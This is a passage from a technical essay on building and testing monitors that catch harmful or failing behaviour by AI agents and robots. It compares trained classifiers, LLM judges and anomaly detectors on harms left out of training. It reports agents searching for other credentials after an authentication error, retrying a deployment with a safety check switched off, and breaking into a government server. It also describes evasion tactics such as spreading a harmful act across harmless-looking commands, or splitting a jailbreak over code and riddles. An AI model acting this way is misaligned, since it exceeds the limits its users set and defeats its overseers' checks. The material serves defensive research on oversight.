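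Another weakness of the older system was that it judged prompts and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden request through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that made sense only alongside the question. The new system reads each answer together with its prompt. A monitor that judges an agent's actions one at a time has the same weakness as the older system, because an agent can spread a harmful act over several harmless-looking commands.

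Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of the system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
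| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four, and finding only one could be luck.

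### Why a classifier might catch a harm it never saw

Different harms can share features. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's log of misbehaviour by its coding agents, and two of them resemble the Medicare breach despite their different subjects. In one, an agent got an authentication error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other credentials, which could have been meant for a different task. In the other, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, so it tried again with the check switched off. In all three cases, an agent met an obstacle and went past a limit somebody had set. A classifier that has learned this pattern from the first two might recognise the third. Signs of concealment could also help a classifier recognise new harms, since agents may hide very different things in similar ways.

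The Gaussian example can show how much a common feature helps. Take the version with 100 measurements, and put the centre of every kind of harm at distance 4 from that of normal runs. Suppose each kind shifts a run by 2 in a direction that all harms share, such as exceeding permission, and by √12 (about 3.5) in a direction of its own, at right angles to the rest. A simple linear probe scores runs along the line from the average normal run to the average labelled harm. After training on m kinds of harm in equal numbers, it catches a share

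Φ(4/√(4 + 12/m) − 1.645)

of a new kind, with false alarms at 5%.

| Kinds of harm in training | New kind of harm caught | Trained kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 41% | 88% |
| 10 | 54% | 74% |
| 30 | 60% | 67% |

When the probe trains on one kind of harm, it mostly learns what is peculiar to that kind. When it trains on more kinds, the peculiarities average out and the direction the kinds share remains. The distance detector catches 29% of each kind here, so the probe overtakes it after training on two. Training on more kinds also makes the probe do worse on the harms it trained on, although a more flexible classifier could avoid much of that loss by learning a separate boundary for each kind.

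If the kinds of harm have no feature in common, the probe catches 5% of cases of a new kind, however many other kinds it has trained on. Even when they do share a feature, the classifier has to learn that feature instead of an easier one.

### Learning the topic or the format instead

Training reinforces any feature that helps separate harmful examples from harmless ones. If most of the harmful examples are about chemistry and most of the harmless ones aren't, a classifier can do well by recognising chemistry. Sharma and colleagues saw some sign of this even with harmless chemistry examples in their training data: false alarms rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

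Guard models' performance also varies widely by subject. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with over 400 categories of risk and over 1,000 rules, drawn from more than 150 policy documents. (It is unrelated to the PolyGuard guard model in the T3 tests.) For each rule, a model wrote examples that break it and then rewrote them as harmless examples on the same topic, so that recognising the topic wouldn't be enough. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples but only 3% of those that broke European data-protection rules. Some of these gaps may reflect what developers chose to block, but a good score on one list of harms is still weak evidence that a guard model will do well on another.

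The format of the data can mislead a classifier in the same way. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, took guard models trained on prompts and chatbot responses and tested them on ATBench, a benchmark of long agent runs. One of them, Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.86 on prompts and responses but only 0.098 on agent runs. Unless its precision was very low, an F1 that low means it caught around 5% of the unsafe runs.

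To fix this, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, agent runs and multi-agent runs. Together with the original prompts and responses, this gave 8,482 examples, about 6,000 of them agent runs. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with an added contrastive loss. This loss pulls together the model's internal representations of different versions of a case if they have the same label, and pushes other examples apart. This should teach the model to represent the harm and ignore the format.

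The resulting model, UniGuard, scored 0.664 on ATBench, compared with 0.426 for a model trained on the same examples without the contrastive loss. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, scored 0.665, and AgentDoG, a guard model designed for agent runs, scored 0.711. UniGuard lost almost none of its ability to classify prompts and responses.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a monitor that flags every run gets an F1 of 0.667 on a test where half the runs are unsafe. UniGuard seems to have learned more than to flag every run, since its F1 rose to 0.750 when it could abstain on the roughly one quarter of runs where its confidence was lowest.

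It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from applying judgements about prompts to agents. The rewritten runs cover 14 kinds of agent failure, including acting without approval and choosing an unsafe tool, and some of these have no direct equivalent in prompts. UniGuard was therefore trained on new harms as well as a new format. Pham and colleagues tried leaving out the single-agent runs (0.624) and the multi-agent runs (0.631), but not both at once. The closest thing to that test is the original Qwen3Guard, which scored 0.098. They don't claim that UniGuard can handle new domains of harm.

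A guard model made for chatbots may be nearly useless on an agent's logs, but training it on a few thousand synthetic agent runs can fix much of the problem.

### Whether invented errors resemble real ones

Real agent failures are scarce, so builders often make their own. *TrajAD* starts with successful runs from an existing collection, changes one step, and has a language model write the rest of the run as if the error had really happened. It uses three types of error:

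- Task failure: the agent reasons badly or takes a wrong action, and doesn't complete the task.
- Process inefficiency: the agent completes the task but goes in circles or takes detours.
- Unwarranted continuation: the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

The dataset has 31,742 altered runs, each paired with its original. The builders chose where to put each error, so they know which step is faulty without hand-labelling. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to decide whether a run is normal and, if not, to name the first faulty step.

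On new runs from the same 13 tasks, the fine-tuned model had an F1 (averaged over the normal and anomalous classes) of 0.818, compared with 0.704 for the same model without fine-tuning. It located and described the faulty step correctly 54% of the time, up from 6%. *TrajAD* concludes that general-purpose models fail at this regardless of scale, but the largest one it tested has 8 billion parameters.

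The builders also trained a version on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web navigation, then tested it on agent tasks in a simulated physical environment. Its F1 was 0.831, almost the same as with training on that domain (0.838) and well above the model without fine-tuning (0.709). Its ability to locate the error transferred less well, at 38% compared with 53% with training on that domain.

So the classifier can spot the error types it was trained on in new settings. The test included only those three types, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a fourth. The types also mostly concern poor work. Unwarranted continuation comes closest to the Medicare breach, since that agent should have stopped when the website refused it, but none of the three types covers breaking into systems.

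The good transfer may have another explanation. In the altered runs, a language model wrote everything after the error, while the normal runs kept their original endings. A classifier could learn to detect the change of author, which would also reveal the faulty step, and the same cue would exist in the unseen domain. Builders can guard against this by having the same model rewrite the endings of normal runs too, without adding an error.

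People checked 500 of the samples and agreed with the labelled error type 96% of the time and the labelled location 95% of the time, which confirms that the labels match the errors. The check doesn't show whether agents make such errors by themselves. That can matter a lot, as Dubey's monitors detected injected failures well but ranked natural ones below healthy runs.

Anthropic tested auto mode on both synthetic and real failures. In auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code, an LLM judge decides whether the agent may run a command. The judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The two sets also contain different harms, so the gap may not be entirely due to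 one set being real. But it is hard to invent actions like the real ones, in which the agent was sincerely trying to help and each action looked like a reasonable next step.

Synthetic failures can still improve a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the judge in response, mainly by giving it more information about the surrounding system. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the strengthened judge caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The withheld attacks were also synthetic, and Anthropic warns against reading the miss rate as the rate on real traffic.

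### Giving a judge written rules

Developers building an LLM judge like the one in auto mode can skip most of the procedure above. They need labelled examples only to check the judge's results and improve the wording of its rules, which they can change in minutes.

Training a classifier can be worth the extra effort when the rules already describe the harm well. Sharma and colleagues found that their fine-tuned classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run than three prompted judges based on a larger Claude model. A prompted judge should have its greatest advantage on new harms, where its performance depends heavily on the kind of rule it has.

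Some rules list specific harms. Auto mode has more than twenty of these rules, against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs and sending internal data to outsiders. They are easy to check and can forbid an action whatever the user says, but they miss any harm that isn't listed. For example, a list written before OpenAI had a name for agent spam would probably not have included it.

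The other kind covers anything the agent does beyond what its user authorised. Auto mode includes this too, and counts whatever the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A judge with this rule could flag the Medicare breach even if the rule didn't mention servers or injected commands, because a user who asks for spending figures has not asked for files on a government machine. The rule could also catch agent spam. It is the better candidate for unforeseen failures because it is about as broad as a label can be.

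The rule also has gaps. Some harms stay within the task, as when an agent with permission to pay invoices pays a forged one. Users can also authorise things they have no right to. If a user tells an agent to get the figures by any means necessary, the request arguably covers breaking into someone else's server. The rule can also produce false alarms, because people never spell out every harmless step a task will need.

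The hardest part is deciding what a vague request permits. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), the judge accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

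Auto mode shows the judge the user's messages and the agent's commands, but leaves out the agent's explanations because they might persuade the judge to approve something it should block. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the judge missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see what they had authorised.

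Since the two kinds of rule have different gaps, developers combine them. Anthropic later added "hard denies", which are actions the judge should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents likewise looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

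OpenAI has also described a method that needs no list of harms. Reasoning models read real conversations and look for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, including signs the users themselves haven't noticed. This can find failures that nobody thought to write a rule about, but only when they affect the user. A user who asks for spending figures and gets them has no reason to react badly, however the agent obtained them.

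## Testing both approaches on failures left out of training

Builders can't collect examples of a failure that nobody has foreseen. They can take a kind of failure that people already know about, build both monitors without it, and see which one catches it:

1. Sort the labelled failures into kinds, such as unauthorised access, leaked data and forged payments.
2. Remove every example of one kind.
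3. Train the harm classifier on the other failures and the harmless runs, and fit the one-class detector to the harmless runs alone.
4. Set each threshold to give the same false positive rate on harmless runs kept out of training.
5. Score the removed failures, plus a fresh set of harmless runs.
6. Put the removed kind back, take out another and repeat.

The kind of failure left out of training also has to stay out of every other decision the builders make, including decisions about one-class detectors. These detectors never train on failures, but Solomon and colleagues used known failures to set their detector's threshold, and Chen and colleagues used unsafe text to choose how many features to keep. Tuning a detector this way gives it some advantage on the failures in its test.

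For an LLM judge, leaving out a kind of failure means deleting the rules that describe it. Testers can't delete what the judge learned in its own training, so it may catch a well-documented harm without a rule and still miss one that appeared last month.

The number of kinds of failure in the test limits what anyone can conclude about unforeseen ones, however many examples there are of each kind. Testing a detector on ten thousand break-ins gives a very precise estimate of how often it catches break-ins, but almost no information about whether it would catch a new kind of failure.

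### What to leave out

Researchers leave out different things, and the scores they get mean different things.

| Left out of training | Still in training | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | Other cases of the same kind from the same source | The monitor recognises more of what it has already seen |
| A whole dataset | Similar harms from other sources | The monitor copes with new wording and formats |
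| A whole category of harm | Other categories, often from the same source | The monitor catches a kind of harm missing from its labels |
| Everything after a certain date | Whatever people knew by then | The monitor would have coped with what came next |

The Gaussian example with 100 measurements shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose there are three kinds of harm that partly share a direction, and a linear probe is trained to detect them. If the testers leave random cases out of training, the probe catches 88% of them at a 5% false positive rate. If they leave out a whole kind and train on the other two, it catches 35% of that kind. The distance detector catches 29% either way. The probe therefore catches about three times as many cases as the detector in the first test, but only six percentage points more in the second.

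(The second test is slightly unfair to the probe. In deployment it would train on all three kinds, and it would then catch 41% of a fourth.)

Most published comparisons of the two approaches test on randomly chosen cases left out of training. In one such comparison, Chen and colleagues' supervised probe caught about twice as much unsafe text as their one-class method.

### The harmless half of the test

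Testing on harms left out of training measures only whether a monitor catches new failures. To measure false alarms, both detectors should also be tested on the same harmless cases, including some of a kind absent from both training sets.

In the two-dimensional version of the example, a new harm lies at (0,4) and a harmless read-only task lies at (0,−4). If all the harmless runs in the test are familiar, the distance detector catches 96% of the new harm with 5% false alarms, and the classifier catches 5%. If half of the harmless runs come from the read-only task instead, the operators have to raise the distance detector's threshold until it flags only 10% of the read-only runs, to keep false alarms at 5% overall. The new harm is exactly as far from the centre as the read-only task, so the detector now catches only 10% of it. The classifier still catches 5%, so almost all of the detector's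 advantage in the first test came from the choice of harmless runs.

Real harms and real new tasks won't be equally far from normal work, so the effect will usually be milder. But a tester can produce nearly any ranking of the two approaches by choosing how much harmless but unfamiliar work to include. It therefore helps to report false alarms separately for familiar tasks, unfamiliar tasks, and harmless runs that resemble the harm left out of training, such as an agent writing files to a server with its owner's permission.

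### Leaving out a dataset

The most thorough test of this kind covers classifiers that detect attacks in a model's input. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 samples in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or tool result for an agent to read. The harmless samples include office emails and ordinary requests to chatbots.

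The main classifier is a linear probe on a model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin tested it in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the samples are shuffled into five parts, and the probe trains on four and faces the fifth, so every dataset appears on both sides. In the stricter version, the probe trains on all the datasets but one and faces the one left out. (Fomin merged two password datasets with the same setup, which left 17 to rotate through.)

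| Model supplying the activations | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.996 misranks about one pair in 250, while one with an AUROC of 0.912 misranks about one in eleven. All four models look equally good in ordinary cross-validation, so a builder couldn't have known from that test to avoid the two smallest.

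Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Fomin compared the Llama probe's accuracy on new samples from a dataset used in training with its accuracy when that dataset was left out. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content, yet when each was left out in turn, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. Results also varied by model. A probe on Llama caught 98.9% of a set of injections hidden in tool results, while one on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

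Fomin also left out harmless datasets. When trained without emails from the energy company Enron, the probe flagged 17% of them, compared with 0.4% of a left-out set of simple instructions. The Enron rate may be higher because two of the remaining datasets contained attacks hidden in emails, so most of the emails in training were malicious.

Some details of the test make the drop look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller. The overall AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 may mean different things for different probes. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Some of the lost AUROC may therefore come from pooling scores that aren't comparable, although AUROC within single mixed datasets also fell as low as 0.655. On the other hand, Fomin chose the layer for each model by its accuracy on left-out datasets, which slightly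 favors those results. The audit also found that 10.5% of the samples, all harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so some of the left-out harmless data wasn't new to the probes.

### Why the classifiers depended on their datasets

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A probe can classify any example from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. A linear classifier on sparse features identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

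To find out which features worked as shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w_j, with its weight when dataset i was missing, w_j^(−i):

r_j = minᵢ w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature that signals harm in general should keep its weight whichever dataset is left out of training, so r_j should be close to 1. If the weight collapses or changes sign when one dataset is left out, the feature was mainly useful for that dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it lost more than half of its weight. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, stricter and laxer cutoffs give percentages from 14% to 56%.

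On Llama, deleting the shortcuts changed the classifier's AUROC by only 0.1 points, because it relied on other features instead. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these particular features cause the gap.

Other standard remedies also failed:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the probe so that nobody can tell the dataset from its internal representation | +0.4 |
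| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Giving every attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Deleting shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

The most informative result came from removing the 16 directions, which raised accuracy on one set of malicious emails by 21 points and lowered it on the injections in tool results by 34. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. So the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, and removing the first also removes some of the second. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings for these remedies, and a better method may exist. More varied data is the obvious thing to try, since recognising a source helps a probe less when every source contains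 both harmful and harmless cases.

Fomin's study doesn't show whether a one-class detector would have done better. It includes a method based on Mahalanobis distance, but that method measures distance to average malicious examples as well as average harmless ones. It was 76.0% accurate, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It flagged fewer of the unfamiliar Enron emails (7% instead of 17%) but missed many more injections hidden in emails.

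### Leaving out a category of harm

A classifier might fail on a new dataset because its format is unfamiliar, yet still recognise a new kind of harm in a familiar format. Fomin also left out all the datasets in a category at once.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
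| Injections hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, AUROC fell by another 2.8 points. Nearly all of the loss in detection was on harmful requests, whose two datasets are so similar that with one in training, the probe could often recognise the other. For injections, training on the other datasets in the category hardly helped, and on one set of malicious emails the probe did ten points better without them. The injection datasets evidently differ so much that leaving out one is nearly as hard a test as leaving out all three.

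The jailbreak result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe had probably seen jailbreaks in training. Fomin's jailbreak category consists of two datasets, but some of the mixed collections also contain jailbreaks. The harmless row shows that novelty also increases false alarms, which rose from 5.8% to 9.5% when all five purely harmless datasets were left out.

LEG, a small guard model designed to judge whether a prompt is safe and mark the words responsible, held up better in a test that kept the dataset the same. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one version on the full WildGuardMix collection of prompts and another with four randomly chosen topics removed at once, then tested both on those topics.

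| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

Performance hardly dropped on three of the four topics. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the model has learned general signs of unsafe requests and doesn't depend on each topic's vocabulary. That conclusion is plausible for violence and fraud. The result for false information is weaker evidence, because the training data still included "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", a separate topic that covers largely the same material.

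Copyright has the least in common with the other topics. Somebody who wants the full text of a novel usually has no violent or deceptive purpose, and the request may read like any other request for a text. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to unsafe prompts, so these F1 scores were probably computed without harmless prompts, which would rule out false alarms. In that case, an F1 of 62.2% means that the classifier caught about 45% of the copyright violations, down from 77%. The Gaussian example predicts such a drop for a new harm that has little in common with the known ones.

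Islam and Surdeanu give no false alarm rate for the version without the four topics. That rate matters because a classifier that reacts to alarming words will recognise a new topic more easily but also stop more harmless work. They also tested LEG on harmless XSTest prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The mid-sized model flagged 5.6% of these prompts after training on WildGuardMix, but 40% after training on a different safety dataset.

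Fomin's tests of an LLM judge include a comparison close to leaving out a rule. Llama 3.1 8B read about 10,000 prompts, some with hidden injections. With instructions only to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, it caught 11% of the injections. Naming this kind of attack in the instructions raised that to 23.5%, with fewer false alarms. Adding three examples raised it to 46%. Telling the judge to act as a security analyst raised it to 93%, but it then flagged 19% of harmless prompts, including 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Current judges are far more capable, so these percentages are out of date, but the experiment is still a good model for testing a judge by deleting a rule, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the detection and false-alarm rates again.

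### Training on the past and testing on what came later

Builders can also choose which failure types to leave out of training by when they appeared. Dorn and Variengien (2024) proposed this in *BELLS* for safeguards that read a model's inputs and outputs, because failures change as models do. They would train a safeguard on the failure types known at one time, then measure how well it detects types that appeared at three later times. They call the loss in accuracy the generalisation gap and expect it to grow unless developers update the safeguard.

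This test comes closest to a builder's real situation, because the builder doesn't decide what counts as a new kind of failure. But it is easy to make the mistake of training on labels that were corrected later. Suppose OpenAI had frozen its training data on 1 July 2026. The agent had broken into the Medicare portal on 19 June, but the security team didn't document the breach until August, so on 1 July the run would have been among the harmless examples. A fair test has to leave it there for training and use the corrected label only for scoring. Correcting the label before training would use information that nobody had on 1 July, and would keep the classifier from learning that the break-in was harmless and the one-class detector from learning that it was normal.

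The disadvantage of testing by date is that a company may switch to a new model, connect new tools and take on new customers between one quarter and the next. If a monitor does worse in the later quarter, the test can't show whether new failures or new harmless work caused the drop. Most failures in the later quarter will also be old kinds happening again, so testers need to score the new kinds separately to see how well the monitor catches them. Testing by category is better for finding out why a monitor fails, though testing by date is good for deciding whether to trust it next quarter.

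### Detecting robot failures without failure data

Robotics researchers have compared the two approaches more directly than anyone has for software agents. A robot's run usually has a clear outcome, such as whether it folded the towel, and researchers can repeat the same task hundreds of times.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue for learning from successes alone in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* A robot trying to put a square on a peg can drop it early or late, leave it tilted or fail to pick it up, and nobody can list all the ways it can fail. Classifiers trained on some of these failures may miss the others. Their system, FAIL-Detect, gives each moment of a run an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

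They compared several scores. The most consistent was a new one called logpZO. A neural network f, trained on observations O from successful runs, gradually turns each observation into random noise Z:

Z = O + ∫₀¹ f(x(u), u) du, with x(0) = O

A network maps each observation to Z, and for familiar observations Z follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The anomaly score is ‖Z‖², the squared distance from the centre. This is the distance detector from the Gaussian example, applied to the network's output.

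Another good score was random network distillation (RND). It starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to copy the first one's outputs on successful runs. Its error is usually larger on unfamiliar inputs, because it wasn't trained on them, so the size of the error serves as the score.

The threshold changes during a run because scores vary more at some points in a task than at others. At each time t, it equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that at most a chosen share of successful runs ever cross the threshold, as long as new runs resemble the ones used to set it.

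Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot when using the best-performing score for each setting. A detector at 76% might catch 72% of failures and flag 20% of successes. A builder has to pick one score beforehand, so would probably do a little worse than these averages.

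FAIL-Detect trained only on successful runs, so every failure in its tests was new to it. Each detector monitored the one task it had trained on, though sometimes under changed conditions. In real-robot tests with a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour, thresholds set in familiar conditions flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that successful runs in these conditions were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

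They didn't compare FAIL-Detect with a classifier trained on failures, since their setting provides no failures to train one on.

### When a new task is not a failure

*SAFE (2025)* takes the opposite position. It concerns vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions and can attempt tasks they were never trained on. A detector that treats anything new as a failure would constantly interrupt such a robot. General-purpose software agents have the same problem of benign novelty.

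SAFE, the detector, trains on both successes and failures from several tasks. It takes the robot model's last-layer activations eₜ at each step t and passes them through a small network g. The failure score adds up the results so far:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones, so people only have to label whether a run failed, not when it went wrong. A second version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and performs about as well.

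The tests left out whole tasks. In one set of simulations, three of ten tasks were missing from training, and in another, one of four. The baselines included logpZO, RND and a nearest-neighbour score. These are the AUROCs on unseen tasks, with overall averages for both kinds of task:

| Robot model and simulation | SAFE | logpZO | RND | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.695 |
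| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.703 |
| π₀ reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.747 | 0.659 | 0.713 |
| Average, unseen tasks | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.739 |
| Average, seen tasks | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.813 |

On tasks from training, SAFE barely beats the nearest-neighbour score. On unseen tasks it drops 3 points, while logpZO and RND, the best scores from FAIL-Detect, each drop about 9. *SAFE* concludes that logpZO and RND overfit to the training tasks. But SAFE's lead is uneven across the four settings. It wins clearly in two, ties in one and loses to all three baselines in the other.

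It would be tempting to read this as a contest between supervised classification and anomaly detection, but the baselines also learned from failures. For logpZO and RND, the researchers trained one anomaly model on successes and another on failures, then subtracted:

score = (distance from successes) − (distance from failures)

The nearest-neighbour score works the same way. So every method in the table used the same labels, and the comparison shows that a trained boundary carries over to new tasks better than a difference between two anomaly scores. The experiment did not test a detector fitted only to successes. Such a detector might have done worse than these baselines because it had less information, or better on some tasks because the failure model can mislead when a new task resembles neither the successes nor the failures.

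In the LIBERO simulations, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would score perfectly. To remove this shortcut, the researchers cut all runs of a task to the same length before scoring them. The same precaution is worth considering when comparing monitors on agents' logs, since failing agents often take more steps.

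The results were much weaker on a real robot. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and left three tasks at a time out of training. No method got an AUROC above 0.64 on the unseen tasks, although SAFE was still the best.

In the simulation with π₀-FAST, activations from failed runs gathered in one region whatever the task was. The paper attributes this to the robot mostly failing in the same way, with unstable movements that left the arm in odd positions. A classifier that had learned this pattern on seven tasks could recognise it on the other three, so the held-out tasks mostly tested it on a familiar kind of failure. The real robot's failures were more varied, and its activations showed no such region. All four methods in the table scored above 0.80 in that simulation, compared with at most 0.64 on the real robot.

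### Different detectors for different failures

The earlier paper *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a monitor that uses a separate detector for each of two types of robot failure. In the first, the robot acts erratically, switching back and forth between plans. In the second, it consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place, or stops making progress.

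For erratic failures, it exploits the way these robots plan. At each planning step the robot predicts a sequence of future actions, carries out the first few and predicts again. The old and new predictions overlap in time. If the robot is following a steady plan, they should roughly agree. Sentinel draws many samples of both, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and adds up the differences over the run:

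ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

The threshold comes from successful runs, so this part is a one-class detector. It can't catch a robot that confidently carries out a bad plan, because that robot's predictions agree with one another.

For those failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model as a judge. It gives the model the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o was slow, taking 14 seconds on average to respond, but that is usually soon enough when a robot has stalled. The faster detector handles robots that are thrashing about, since they need to be caught sooner.

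Together they caught over 97% of failures, 18% more than either one alone. Neither part needed examples of failures, but the judge did need a description of the task, which an ordinary anomaly detector never gets. That description allowed Sentinel to detect wrong results even when the movements looked normal.

The consistency detector did less well by itself in later tests. The *SAFE* experiments gave it 10 samples per step instead of the 256 in the original design. Its AUROC on unseen tasks ranged from 0.853 with one robot model, the best of any method there, to 0.479 with another, so whether failures are erratic evidently depends on the robot.

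### Sparse features and explanations

A supervised monitor can also explain its alarms. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split a robot model's activations into features. They kept the features that reliably matched a concept such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". For each feature, the monitor records whether it is active, how much of the time it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switches on and off. A logistic classifier trained on successful and failed runs computes a failure score from these numbers.

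Since the score is a weighted sum, the monitor can show which concepts raised it. If the model is about to close the gripper but has never represented the gripper as near the bowl, the explanation is that it is closing the gripper too early. With only an anomaly score, the operator has to work out the explanation, which was one of Sommer and Paxson's complaints about intrusion detectors.

With the robot model π₀.₅ in simulation, restricting the monitor to named features did not hurt its performance. Its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor using the full activations. It caught 99% of failures and flagged 3% of successes, while the full-activation monitor caught 95% and flagged 6%.

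These scores are far higher than SAFE's, but the test was easier. The π₀.₅ tests used the training tasks with new starting positions. Only the OpenVLA tests included a task missing from training, and their headline scores (0.89 to 1.00 for the main version of the monitor) combine results on that task with results on familiar tasks from new starting positions.

On a physical robot, the main monitor scored 0.70 on a task with a stove and 0.60 on one with cups, but there were too few attempts to rule out chance. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the monitor had little failing behaviour to detect. The best version of the monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.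 Each monitor was trained on all the attempts except the one it was tested on, so the experiment did not test detection of a new kind of failure.

### An unseen task and an unseen kind of failure

A robot that has only been monitored lifting pots may drop a cup, which is an old failure on a new task. Another robot may knock over a glass while folding a towel, as it has done many times before, which is a new failure on an old task. The Medicare breach was also a new failure on an old task, since the agent was doing ordinary web research.

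| Study | Does the monitor train on failures? | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Yes | A dataset or a category of attack |
| Islam and Surdeanu | Yes | Four topics of harm |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Every failure, on familiar tasks |
| *SAFE* | Yes | Tasks |
| Agia and colleagues | No | Every failure, on familiar tasks |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Yes | Starting positions, and one task with OpenVLA |

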